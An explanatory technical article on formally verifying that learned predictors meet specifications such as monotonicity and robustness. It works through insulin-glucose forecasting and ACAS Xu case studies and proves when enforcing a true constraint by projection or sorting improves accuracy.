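# Guaranteeing that learned predictors meet formal specifications, and what it costs in accuracy

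## Predictors, specifications and kinds of guarantee

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that a computer learns from data. It maps an input, such as a set of sensor readings, to an output, such as the time left before an aircraft bearing fails. Many predictors are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions; training sets the weights.

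A formal specification is a precise rule that a predictor's outputs must obey for every input in a stated domain. For a medical device, one such rule might be that more insulin never raises the predicted glucose level. Engineers want these rules where a wrong output can hurt someone. Researchers try to build predictors that obey a rule and to prove that existing predictors obey it. For the second task they use a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that a trained predictor meets a specification or to find an input on which it fails. Verifiers have had an annual competition since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 of them.

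### Training and average loss

To train a predictor f, a developer collects n examples, each an input x with its correct output y, and chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong a single prediction is. For a numerical output the loss is often the squared difference between prediction and truth. For a class label it can be 0 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the examples small:

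(1/n) · [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A smaller average means that the predictor fits the data better. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that would reduce the loss fastest.

A predictor can fit its training examples well and do badly on new ones, so developers test it on examples held back from training. The average loss on this test set estimates the average loss on new inputs, as long as the new inputs come from the same source. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the average loss of a classifier over all possible inputs, counting 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one and weighting each input by the probability that it comes up in use. The result is the probability of failure on a random demand, a measure that the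 industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also uses.

That sum weights each input only by how often it occurs. An input that comes up once in a million uses adds at most one millionth to the error, however much damage a mistake on it would do, and a test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1 percent chance of containing it. Bensalem and colleagues divide the total error into error due to imperfect training, error due to the limits of the chosen network design, and error that no classifier could remove because the labels are uncertain. This division helps a developer decide what to work on, but it does not show which inputs the errors fall on, so a rule about all inputs has to be stated separately.

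### The form of a specification

Most specifications fit one pattern:

for all inputs x in domain D, if P(x) then C(x, f(x))

D is the input domain, the set of inputs over which the rule must hold. P is a condition on the input, and C is a requirement on the output, which may also mention the input. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) uses this pattern with a box as the domain, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input feature. Its example is that a moving vehicle must stop if an object comes in front of it. Papers on verification often combine D and P into one condition. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), for example, defines a specification as a condition on the input paired with a condition on the output.

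A counterexample is an input in D for which P is true and C is false. A single counterexample refutes the specification, but checking finitely many inputs cannot prove it when D is continuous. Verifiers therefore test the negated specification by asking whether a counterexample exists anywhere in D. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the answer "satisfiable" comes with a counterexample, while "unsatisfiable" ("unsat" in result tables) means that the property is proved.

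### Four types of rule

The simplest type is an output bound, which keeps f(x) between two limits for every x in D and needs no condition P. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network predicts operating settings for a power grid, and one rule keeps each generator's output between its minimum and maximum. The domain consists of electricity demands close to one that is known to have a workable solution. Some of the grid's constraints are hard to meet exactly, so the property to verify is that the worst violation stays within a tolerance.

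An if-then rule links the output to the input. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is the network's output. Under one rule, a network must never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that all 42 networks to which this rule applied satisfy it.

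Monotonicity means that raising one input feature, with the others fixed, never lowers the output (or never raises it, as with insulin and glucose). Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2021), in *SaDe*, give it as a formula over two inputs, which in slightly tidied notation reads:

for all x, x′ in D, if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Some databases, for example, use a network to estimate how many rows a query will return, and the estimate should grow when the input grows. A counterexample to this rule must be a pair of inputs, since no single input can break it. The rule still fits the general pattern if "input" means a pair of inputs, and *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) formalises it this way. A hyperproperty is a property that compares several runs of the same function. The verifier must then reason about two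 copies of the network at once. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing specifications, allowed only one network per query, so users merged two copies into one file. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), this workaround stopped verifiers from reusing for one copy what they had worked out about the other. Version 2.0 lets users declare that two networks are the same.

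Local robustness requires that, if the correct class of a chosen input x₀ is c, every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each feature also receives class c. Researchers have studied this type of specification more than any other, largely because tiny changes to an image can flip a classifier's answer. Katz and colleagues tested it at five points on one ACAS Xu network. At one of these points, they found an input within 0.05 that changed the advisory and proved that no such input existed within 0.025. Global robustness covers all pairs of nearby inputs instead of the neighbourhood of a single point, and Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

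A single predictor may have to meet several types of rule. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks to the competition that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component. The robustness rules change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5 to 40 percent, the monotonicity rules shift inputs by 5 to 20 percent, and the if-then rules require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges. How much a rule covers depends on D, and these monotonicity rules apply only around points picked from the test data, so they are much weaker than the formula above.

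### Four strengths of claim

Saying that a predictor "meets" a specification can mean different things. A delivery vehicle might have a predictor f that takes the distance x to the nearest obstacle, from 0 to 100 metres, and outputs a speed. The specification is that f(x) = 0 whenever x is at most 10.

The weakest claim is that f never broke the rule on the test data. If the test drives never brought the vehicle within 10 metres of anything, every predictor passes, including one that commands full speed at 5 metres.

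A statistical claim is that violations are rare, with a stated confidence. It requires testing on fresh inputs, sampled at random from the conditions of use. If 3,000 of them show no violation, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs break the rule. Such a test would expose a predictor that always speeds at close range, unless close range is very rare. But if f commands full speed only between 7.300 and 7.301 metres, and all distances are equally likely, only 1 in 100,000 draws will fall in that gap. The statistical claim is then true even though the vehicle will not stop at some distances.

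A proof that the specification holds for all inputs in D rules out the gap. A verifier that can settle the question would return a distance inside the gap as a counterexample, and the proof would succeed only after retraining had removed the gap.

The vehicle can crash even if f obeys its rule. At 15 metres per second, with brakes that decelerate it at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop, but f can obey the rule by commanding a stop only 10 metres from the obstacle. A proof for the whole system has to include the brakes, the sensor and the obstacle's movement, and its rule has to be about collisions rather than commanded speeds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes the same distinction between relations of inputs to outputs, which a verifier can check on the predictor alone, and relations of inputs to outcomes, which require a model of the world.

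The order reflects how much each claim covers beyond the cases tested. It is not a strict chain of implication, since a system can be safe despite a faulty predictor if, say, an independent emergency brake catches every error. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses a finer scale of eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee, through ad hoc and automated testing, to a proof short enough for people to read. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) separates exact methods from one-sided ones, which compute only a bound on the output. The rule holds if the bound satisfies it, but may or may not hold otherwise.

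These differences matter outside toy examples, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient because a network has infinitely many possible inputs. Their own proofs covered the networks alone. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then analysed the networks together with a model of the two aircraft. They made assumptions that favoured the system, including perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight. They tried to prove that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, but found violations, usually in under a minute. In one violation, the system turned back an aircraft that was already moving clear of the intruder's path.

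Bak and Tran also measured how often random simulation would have found these cases, using 100 batches of 1.5 million runs for each of two situations. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 unsafe encounters on average. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none, despite their size. Bak and Tran did prove the whole system safe in a narrower case, in which the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the system rounds its measurements to a grid before passing them to the networks. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a real violation in the unrounded system.

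### What a guarantee depends on

Every proof applies only to the domain and the rule that someone wrote down. In both of their papers, Goyal and colleagues suggest setting the limits of the box to the smallest and largest values in the training data. This is practical, but if the oldest patient in the data was 80, a proof over that box does not cover a patient of 85.

A specification can be wrong. One ACAS Xu specification required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A rule too weak to exclude the harm it was meant to prevent is worse than one that is too strict, because the verifier reports success and nothing prompts anyone to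 look again. Weak rules are also more likely when the goal is hard to define formally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice, since whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world.

Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, so a proof about the real-valued function may not hold for the deployed network. VNN-LIB 2.0 requires users to state explicitly when they accept this risk. The competition had a related problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed small numerical errors, which Ladner and colleagues point out effectively loosened the specification. One verifier could correctly prove the original specification while another returned a counterexample that was valid only for the loosened one. Since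 2026, a counterexample has to lie exactly inside the input domain.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that formal verification gives a 100 percent guarantee "given specified assumptions". It adds that the methods available at the time could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

Finally, a specification usually doesn't require accuracy. A predictor that outputs the same number for every input is perfectly monotone and robust, but useless. Goyal and colleagues therefore define the learning problem as finding the function with the smallest loss on the training data among all those that satisfy the specification over the whole domain. A specification used in training this way is called a constraint.

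## Why the best-fitting predictor can break a specification

Ordinary training minimises only the average loss, so whether the resulting predictor obeys a rule depends on the data and on the kind of predictor. The insulin rule is an example. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it by injection or pump. They try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A predictor can forecast their glucose, for instance an hour ahead, from recent sensor readings and insulin doses, and an insulin pump's controller can use the forecast to choose the next dose. The specification is that more insulin never raises the forecast when all other inputs are fixed.

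### Inputs that the data barely cover

The average loss depends only on predictions at the inputs in the data, while a monotonicity rule compares predictions at any two inputs in the domain that differ in one feature. If the insulin dose hardly varies in the data, the loss is almost the same whatever effect the predictor gives it. Suppose that a forecast is a linear function of the dose u and of other inputs that are uncorrelated with u, and that the best-fitting slope for u is −40 mg/dL per unit of insulin. Changing this slope by Δ, and adjusting the constant term to compensate, raises the mean squared error by

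Δ² · Var(u)

where Var(u) is the variance of the doses. If the doses have a standard deviation of 0.1 unit, reversing the slope to +40 adds 80² · 0.01 = 64. Researchers usually report the square root of the mean squared error (RMSE), which has the same units as glucose. An RMSE of 46 mg/dL would rise only to 46.7, although the predictor now has the effect of insulin backwards.

With such a small difference, chance can decide which slope a trained network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. In its examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and predicting clinical risk from health records, predictors with equal test scores behaved very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding*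 (2022) adds that the more underspecified a problem is, the more the result depends on arbitrary and random factors in training.

### Correlations that oppose the causal rule

More varied data can settle a slope that the existing data barely determine, but a slope can also have the wrong sign when the data determine it well. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people usually take insulin with meals, in doses almost proportional to the carbohydrate they eat. Suppose that each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 4 mg/dL over the next hour, each unit of insulin lowers it by 30 mg/dL over the same hour, and a patient takes 1 unit for every 10 grams. In this patient's records, each extra unit of insulin comes with 10 extra grams of carbohydrate, and glucose ends up 4 · 10 − 30 = 10 mg/dL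 higher. The best-fitting slope for a predictor that receives the doses but not the meals is therefore +10, and more data from the same patient won't change it.

Recording the meals does not fully solve the problem. If the dose is always exactly a tenth of the carbohydrate, a predictor that gives insulin a slope of −30 and carbohydrate a slope of +4 makes the same forecasts as one that gives insulin +10 and carbohydrate 0. Their forecasts differ only at meals where the patient departs from the usual ratio. Meal records are also often incomplete. Prendin and colleagues mention a participant in a public dataset who logged 31 meals in a period when at least 141 would be expected.

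Automated pumps create a similar correlation, because they deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, measured this in a simulator of diabetes patients accepted by the US Food and Drug Administration. In ordinary simulated records, the correlation between background insulin (the small amounts a pump delivers around the clock) and later glucose was +0.45, with a slope of +65.5 mg/dL per unit. When Namazi and Shakeri changed the insulin but kept the patient, history and meals the same, the correlation was −0.93, with a slope of −11.5 mg/dL per unit.

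A predictor with a positive slope is valid for forecasting as long as the pump behaves as it did in the data, because a larger dose is then a sign that glucose will be higher. The predictor fails when someone uses it to choose the dose, because the dose then no longer follows glucose in the same way. The specification is about the effect of changing the dose, which the average loss on passively collected records doesn't measure.

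### Data that break the rule

Some pairs of records contradict the rule. Two records may start with the same glucose readings, but the one with more insulin may end at a higher glucose level because the patient ate a snack without logging it. Prendin and colleagues list exercise, stress, alcohol, illness and the menstrual cycle among the other influences on glucose that predictors usually do not receive as inputs.

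Let x and x′ be two inputs that differ only in that x′ contains more insulin, and let their recorded outcomes be y = 180 and y′ = 200. A predictor with zero training loss has f(x) = 180 and f(x′) = 200, so it breaks the rule. Exact matches like this are rare when the inputs are continuous sensor readings, but near matches can also lead a predictor to break the rule if it fits both outcomes closely and responds only weakly to the small differences in the other inputs.

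### Noise and flexible predictors

Even if insulin lowers glucose on average throughout the data, random errors can reverse the order of individual points. Suppose the true slope is −20 mg/dL per unit and each recorded outcome has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. Between doses of 1.0 and 1.1 units, glucose should fall by 2 mg/dL. The difference between two single outcomes has a standard deviation of about 14 mg/dL, so the larger dose will show the higher glucose 44 percent of the time. A predictor flexible enough to pass through every point would reproduce all these reversals. To bring the chance of a reversal below 1 percent, it would have to average about 270 outcomes at each dose. A large network can bend wherever that lowers the training loss, whereas a straight line averages over all the data.

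A flexible predictor can also break a rule where there are no data. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives an example with five loan applicants, whose loans rise with both income and the length of their employment contract. A decision tree, which predicts through nested yes-or-no questions, classifies all five correctly. For contracts shorter than 10, the tree grants a high loan if income is at least $30,000 and none otherwise. For contracts of 10 or more, it grants a high loan if income is at least $50,000 and a medium one otherwise. An applicant who earns $30,000 therefore gets a high loan with a contract of 9 but only a medium one with a contract of 10. None of the five applicants combines a short contract with an income of $30,000 or more, so the tree could give any answer there and still fit the data perfectly.

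### The glucose study of 2020

*Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) tests whether glucose predictors trained on data from real patients obey the insulin rule. The networks are tiny by current standards, but the study illustrates the problem clearly because it compares the test errors of several predictors with proofs about the same predictors.

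The data came from the observation period of a clinical trial that Breton, Patek and colleagues reported in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Insulin Informed Advisory System* (2018). Kushner and colleagues first give the number of participants as 24 and later, for the same data, as 29 adults and adolescents aged 11 to 57, without explaining the difference. The trial paper's abstract reports a cohort of 24. Participants contributed an average of about 38 days of glucose and insulin-pump records each, with a reading every five minutes.

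Each predictor received seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses, covering the previous 30 minutes, and forecast glucose 60 minutes ahead. Kushner and colleagues used 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for testing, with at least three hours between any training and test records. They compared three networks:

- A plain network had two layers of eight units each.
- A split network processed glucose and insulin separately in its first layer and combined them in its second. Dutta and colleagues had introduced this layout in 2018 for a controller that doses insulin.
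- A sign-constrained network had the split layout, with limits on the signs of its weights that guarantee the insulin rule.

The naive baseline forecast that glucose would stay at its current level.

| Predictor | RMSE (mg/dL) | Forecasts within 20% of the true value | Insulin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 46 | 63% | Broken |
| Split network | 47 | 62% | Broken |
| Sign-constrained network | 46 | 61% | Proved |
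| Naive baseline | 56 | 58% | Obeyed, since it ignores insulin |

To check the rule, Kushner and colleagues joined two copies of a network that shared every input except one insulin dose. They then used a solver to bound how far the forecast could rise when that dose increased by at most 0.1 unit, and repeated this for each of the seven doses. The check covered glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL, with changes of at most 25 mg/dL between consecutive readings. The dose under test ranged from 0 to 5 units, and the other doses were at most 0.1 unit.

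The forecasts of the plain and split networks could rise by almost 25 mg/dL when a dose increased by 0.1 unit. The steepest rise was in the split network, whose forecast rose at a rate of up to 250 mg/dL per unit of the dose given 15 minutes before the latest reading. For the sign-constrained network, the solver confirmed that no increase in any of the seven doses could raise the forecast.

The first counterexample was not very realistic. Its glucose readings jumped from 151 to 176 and back to 151 within ten minutes, a pattern that Kushner and colleagues admit is seldom seen in patients. They therefore repeated the analysis with 10,800 glucose traces from the trial, so that the solver could vary only the insulin. The worst violations were about the same size as before.

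One counterexample for the split network uses a trace with readings of 81, 79, 77, 76, 75, 72 and 43 mg/dL. Raising the dose 15 minutes before the last reading from 0.21 to 0.31 units raises the forecast from 181.4 to 207.7, a rate of 263 mg/dL per unit. The rate can exceed the 250 of the earlier analysis because the 25 mg/dL limit on changes did not apply to recorded traces, and the last drop in this one is 29. Kushner and colleagues describe 25 mg/dL in five minutes as the limit of what is clinically reasonable, so the trace is real but unusual. The solver, not the patient, chose the doses. Still, a reading of 43 is dangerously low, and a reversed response to insulin could do a lot of harm at that level.

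### Do mealtime doses explain the violations?

Kushner and colleagues suggest that the networks may have attributed the effect of meals to insulin. Patients take large doses before eating, and the meal then raises their glucose, but the networks' inputs include the dose and not the meal.

This explanation is plausible, but Kushner and colleagues did not test it. Before training, they removed sequences in which a meal fell between the inputs and the time of the forecast, which should have removed much of the misleading pattern. Some of it may have remained, because patients don't log every meal and the description of the filter does not make clear whether it also removed sequences with meals during the 30 minutes of inputs. Training the same networks with and without the filter, or with meals as an additional input, and comparing the violations could test the explanation.

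The data also gave the networks little information about the effect of insulin, because about 98 percent of the insulin values were below 0.1 unit, the level of background delivery. Extending the range of allowed doses from 5 to 10 units, well beyond anything in the data, did not make the worst violations any worse. Kushner and colleagues conclude that small doses are enough to produce the worst cases, as in both of their printed counterexamples, so the violations do not come only from doses far larger than those in training.

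Kushner and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for low, normal and high glucose, with a stricter limit of 15 mg/dL on changes between readings and a ceiling of 300 mg/dL on high glucose. Only 6 percent of the readings were low (below 70 mg/dL), while 44 percent were normal and 48 percent were high. The plain and split networks still broke the rule in every range, but the violations were much smaller at high glucose than at normal or low glucose.

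They offer two possible reasons. One is that the data contain many high readings. The other is that patients with high glucose often take correction doses without eating, so the records show insulin lowering glucose. The amount of data cannot be the whole reason, because the normal range held 44 percent of the readings, compared with 32 percent for the range from 180 to 300, and still had larger violations. The correction doses fit the pattern better, which suggests that a network learns the right direction where the records show insulin acting alone. This is consistent with the mealtime explanation but does not prove it.

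### Equal errors, different doses

No one could have told from the test errors of 46, 47 and 46 mg/dL which network obeyed the rule. Each test record contains the doses a patient took and the glucose level that followed, but not what would have happened at another dose. The RMSE therefore measures the error of forecasts at the recorded doses, while the rule compares forecasts at two doses, at least one of which the patient never took. The test records also came from the same people with the same habits as the training records, so any misleading correlation in the training data was also in the test data. Someone who chose the network with the largest share of forecasts within 20 percent of the true value would have picked the plain network, which breaks the rule.

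Prendin and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a tool that recommends doses, whereas Kushner and colleagues did not connect their networks to a controller. Prendin and colleagues trained two versions of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of network for sequences, on six weeks of data from one patient. In one version, fixed filters first converted insulin and carbohydrate into estimates of how much of each was still active in the body. The 60-minute RMSE was 33.45 mg/dL with the filters and 33.16 mg/dL without them. Estimates of how much each input contributed to a forecast indicated that insulin mostly lowered the forecasts of the version with filters and raised those of the version without them.

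The tool waits until two hours after a meal and acts only if glucose is above 180. It then chooses the dose that minimises

(forecast − 120)² + 10 · dose²

so it aims for 120 mg/dL while keeping the dose small. If the forecast is g without a correction and changes by s for each unit of insulin, the best dose is

s · (120 − g) / (s² + 10)

or zero if this number is negative. Take g = 220. With a slope of s = −20, the tool recommends 4.9 units. With s = +20 the formula gives a negative number, so it recommends nothing, and the same is true for any positive slope as long as the forecast is above 120.

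Prendin and colleagues observed this behaviour when they replayed five post-meal periods in a simulation fitted to the patient's data. The tool never recommended a correction when it used the LSTM without filters. With the other LSTM, it typically recommended one correction per period, and the median share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 60.9 to 79.2 percent. Five simulated periods from one patient are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, but they show that the slightly more accurate predictor can be useless for recommending corrections.

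The error could be worse if the controller also acted at low glucose. With a forecast of 70 and a slope of +20, the same formula would give 2.4 units of insulin to a patient who needs none. Kushner and colleagues warn of this danger, which can end in coma or death. Commercial pumps cannot correct the mistake because they deliver only insulin, which does not raise glucose.

Obeying the rule does not guarantee a safe dose either, because the rule requires only that s is not positive. Suppose the patient's true slope is −20 but the predictor's is −5. For a forecast of 220, the formula now gives 14.3 units instead of 4.9, because the same predicted fall takes more insulin. At the true slope, that dose would lower glucose by 286 mg/dL, which is more than the patient's entire glucose level. Kushner and colleagues found that the sign-constrained network responded less strongly to insulin than the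 other two, but they did not compare its response with the true effect in patients. Their proof therefore rules out a reversed response, but a controller using this network could still overdose a patient.

### Tests of newer glucose predictors

Reversed responses are still common in larger and more recent predictors. Namazi and Shakeri trained seven forecasters, one of which ignores insulin by design, on simulated records of adults with an automated insulin pump. They then changed the insulin plans of patients held out of training and compared each forecast with the simulator's result four hours later. When the background insulin changed, the other six forecasters predicted the right direction in only 4.7 to 9.5 percent of cases. For boluses, which are single larger doses, the range was 47.8 to 85.7 percent.

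A simple statistical model with few parameters scored lowest on background insulin, so excess flexibility is unlikely to be the main cause. Namazi and Shakeri think the forecasters probably learned the pump's pattern of giving more insulin when glucose is high, though they stress that their correlations do not prove it. The simple model was also the best at predicting the direction of bolus effects, at 85.7 percent, but it picked the best of 14 possible bolus changes in only 6 percent of cases. As in the example with too weak a slope, a model can predict the direction of an effect correctly and still lead to the wrong dose.

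In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) found similar reversals in predictors trained on real records from 25 people with automated pumps. When glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, they added a correction dose of up to 2 units to the inputs and checked whether the forecast rose. They compared four ordinary neural networks with a small physiological model, whose equations fix the direction of insulin's effect, and with a network trained to stay close to that model. The table gives the mean absolute error of each participant's 60-minute forecasts, as a median across participants, separately for periods with and without records of background insulin. The last column gives the median share of forecasts that did not rise at the largest added dose.

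| Predictor | Error with background records (mg/dL) | Error without them (mg/dL) | Forecasts that did not rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 24.41 | 25.23 | 1% |
| Gated recurrent unit | 23.00 | 24.77 | 11% |
| Transformer | 24.27 | 26.10 | 41% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 23.66 | 24.46 | 71% |
| Physiology-guided network | 25.00 | 24.21 | 85% |
| Physiological model | 28.01 | 25.72 | 100% |

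The gated recurrent unit had the lowest error when background records were available, but it got the direction of a correction dose's effect wrong almost nine times out of ten. The physiology-guided network was much better on direction without a clear loss of accuracy, but it still failed in about one case in seven. Its response was also weak, since 2 extra units of insulin lowered the median 60-minute forecast by only 3.9 mg/dL. These failure rates come from a finite set of tests, and only the physiological model satisfies the rule on all inputs, because its equations do not allow any other response.

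*Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) accounts for the problem during training by imposing the known effects of insulin and meals as constraints on the predictor. It then uses the predictor's forecasts to choose doses.

In *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025), Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues applied the 2020 proof technique to a more detailed predictor made of ten small networks, each of which models one step, such as the absorption of insulin under the skin. They trained the networks on simulated data from equations that obey the rules, so unlogged meals and sensor errors could not distort the training. Only two of the ten networks fully met their specifications, even though the check treated the very smallest changes as zero. Among the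 other eight, the largest violation for blood glucose was 0.02 mg/dL. Clean data and a suitable structure thus made the violations small enough to be harmless, but did not remove them.

The check covered only the part of the predictor that all patients share. For each patient, Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues trained another network on real data and added its output to the predicted change in glucose. They report a 60-minute RMSE of 41 mg/dL for the combined predictor, but they don't report checking whether it still obeys the rules.

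## When a constraint costs accuracy and when it improves it

The best function that obeys a specification cannot have a lower expected loss than the best function overall, because the specification only removes candidates. But constrained predictors sometimes make smaller errors on new data than unconstrained ones. Training on limited, noisy data does not find the best function, and a true rule can correct some of the errors the noise causes.

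### The cost of the specification and the cost of the method

Let R(f) be the expected loss of a predictor f, which is its average loss over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. Let C be the set of functions that obey the specification, and let M be the subset of C that a particular method can produce. The lowest loss within reach of the method exceeds the lowest loss of any function by

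min_M R − min R = (min_C R − min R) + (min_M R − min_C R)

where min R is the minimum over all functions. The first bracket is the cost of the specification, which no method can avoid. The second is the cost of the method, which a more flexible method could reduce. Neither can be negative.

Suppose an input x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the outcome is x², and a predictor's output must never fall as x rises. The function x² obeys this rule, so the specification does not reduce accuracy. If a method can produce only straight lines with a slope of zero or more, its best predictor is x − 1/6. The mean squared error of this line is 1/180, about 6 percent of the variance of the outcome, and all of it comes from the method's restriction to straight lines.

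For squared loss, the best function f₀ gives the average outcome for each input. Any other function f has the expected loss

R(f) = R(f₀) + ‖f − f₀‖²

where ‖f − f₀‖² is the average squared difference between f and f₀. The cost of the specification is therefore the squared distance from f₀, "the truth" in what follows, to the nearest function in C. It is zero if the truth obeys the rule.

*Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (2025) separates approximation error, which remains even if training finds the best function in a class, from estimation error, which comes from having finite data. Both costs are differences in approximation error. An experiment that trains a predictor with and without a constraint also includes any change in estimation error, so accuracy improves if the constraint lowers estimation error by more than it raises approximation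 error. The sign-constrained glucose network of Kushner and colleagues had the same test error as the plain network, but its constraint may have raised approximation error and lowered estimation error by the same amount.

### A four-point example

Suppose that measurements at four increasing doses are 10, 7, 8 and 4, and that the outcome must never increase with the dose. The measurements break the rule between the second and third doses. The closest sequence that obeys it, in squared error, replaces 7 and 8 with their average:

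10, 7.5, 7.5, 4

A standard algorithm for longer sequences, pool adjacent violators, repeats this averaging until no neighbouring values are in the wrong order.

If the true values are 10, 8, 7 and 4, the measurements have a total squared error of (7 − 8)² + (8 − 7)² = 2, and the constrained fit reduces it to 0.5. If the true values are 10, 7, 8 and 4, the measurements are exact and the constraint raises the error from 0 to 0.5. The constraint's effect depends on whether the rule is true, which we cannot tell from these four measurements because the data and the fit are the same in both cases.

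### Projection onto a true rule

The improvement in the first case is an instance of a general theorem. A set C is convex if every weighted average of two functions in C is also in C. Monotone functions form a convex set, and so do functions that stay between two fixed limits. The projection of an estimate f onto C is the function p in C that is closest to f. If C is convex and contains f₀, then

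‖p − f₀‖² ≤ ‖f − f₀‖² − ‖f − p‖²

so the projection is never further from the truth than the original estimate, and is strictly closer whenever f breaks the rule.

The proof is short, and *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) gives a version of it for vectors. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the average product of two functions a and b. For any t between 0 and 1, the function p + t(f₀ − p) is a weighted average of p and f₀, so it lies in C and cannot be closer to f than p is:

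‖f − p‖² ≤ ‖f − p − t(f₀ − p)‖² = ‖f − p‖² − 2t⟨f − p, f₀ − p⟩ + t²‖f₀ − p‖²

Cancelling ‖f − p‖² and dividing by 2t gives ⟨f − p, f₀ − p⟩ ≤ (t/2)‖f₀ − p‖². Since t can be as small as we like, ⟨f − p, f₀ − p⟩ cannot be positive. Now expand the distance from the estimate to the truth:

‖f − f₀‖² = ‖f − p‖² + ‖p − f₀‖² − 2⟨f − p, f₀ − p⟩

The last term adds zero or more, so ‖f − f₀‖² is at least ‖f − p‖² + ‖p − f₀‖², which is the theorem.

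The proof doesn't depend on where f came from, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a table of four numbers. But it covers only the total error, and the error at a single input can rise. If the true values in the example were 10, 7, 6 and 4, the total would fall from 4 to 2.5, but the second value would go from correct to 0.5 too high. The proof also requires the projection and the final evaluation to weight the inputs in the same way, so a projection that minimises distance on the training data may increase the error in use if the inputs differ from the training data.

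Projecting a finished predictor onto the constraint set gives the same result as training it under the constraint only in some cases. *Convex Structure-Preserving EDMD* (Ehrhardt and Zinihi, 2026) proves this equivalence for linear least-squares models with a convex constraint, if the data determine the model uniquely and the projection's distance weights inputs as the data do. The equivalence does not hold in general for neural networks, because the functions that a network of fixed size can produce do not form a convex set. The theorem does apply to correcting the network's outputs, and several network designs listed in *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) include a projection as a layer.

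### Sorting the predictions

A monotone rule allows an even simpler correction. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2008), in *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement*, consider an estimate f of a function f₀ that never decreases on the interval from 0 to 1. They evaluate f on a fine, evenly spaced grid and sort the values into increasing order. The sorted function f\* satisfies

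(∫ |f\*(x) − f₀(x)|ᵖ dx)^(1/p) ≤ (∫ |f(x) − f₀(x)|ᵖ dx)^(1/p)

for every p ≥ 1. This covers the average absolute error (p = 1), the root mean squared error (p = 2) and, as a limit, the largest error anywhere.

Sorting estimates never raises their total squared error when the true values follow the same order. If two true values satisfy s ≤ t and their estimates a and b are in the wrong order, with a > b, swapping the estimates lowers the total squared error by 2(a − b)(t − s), which is never negative. A longer list can be sorted by a series of such swaps. With several inputs, Chernozhukov and colleagues sort along one input at a time, and the guarantee still holds.

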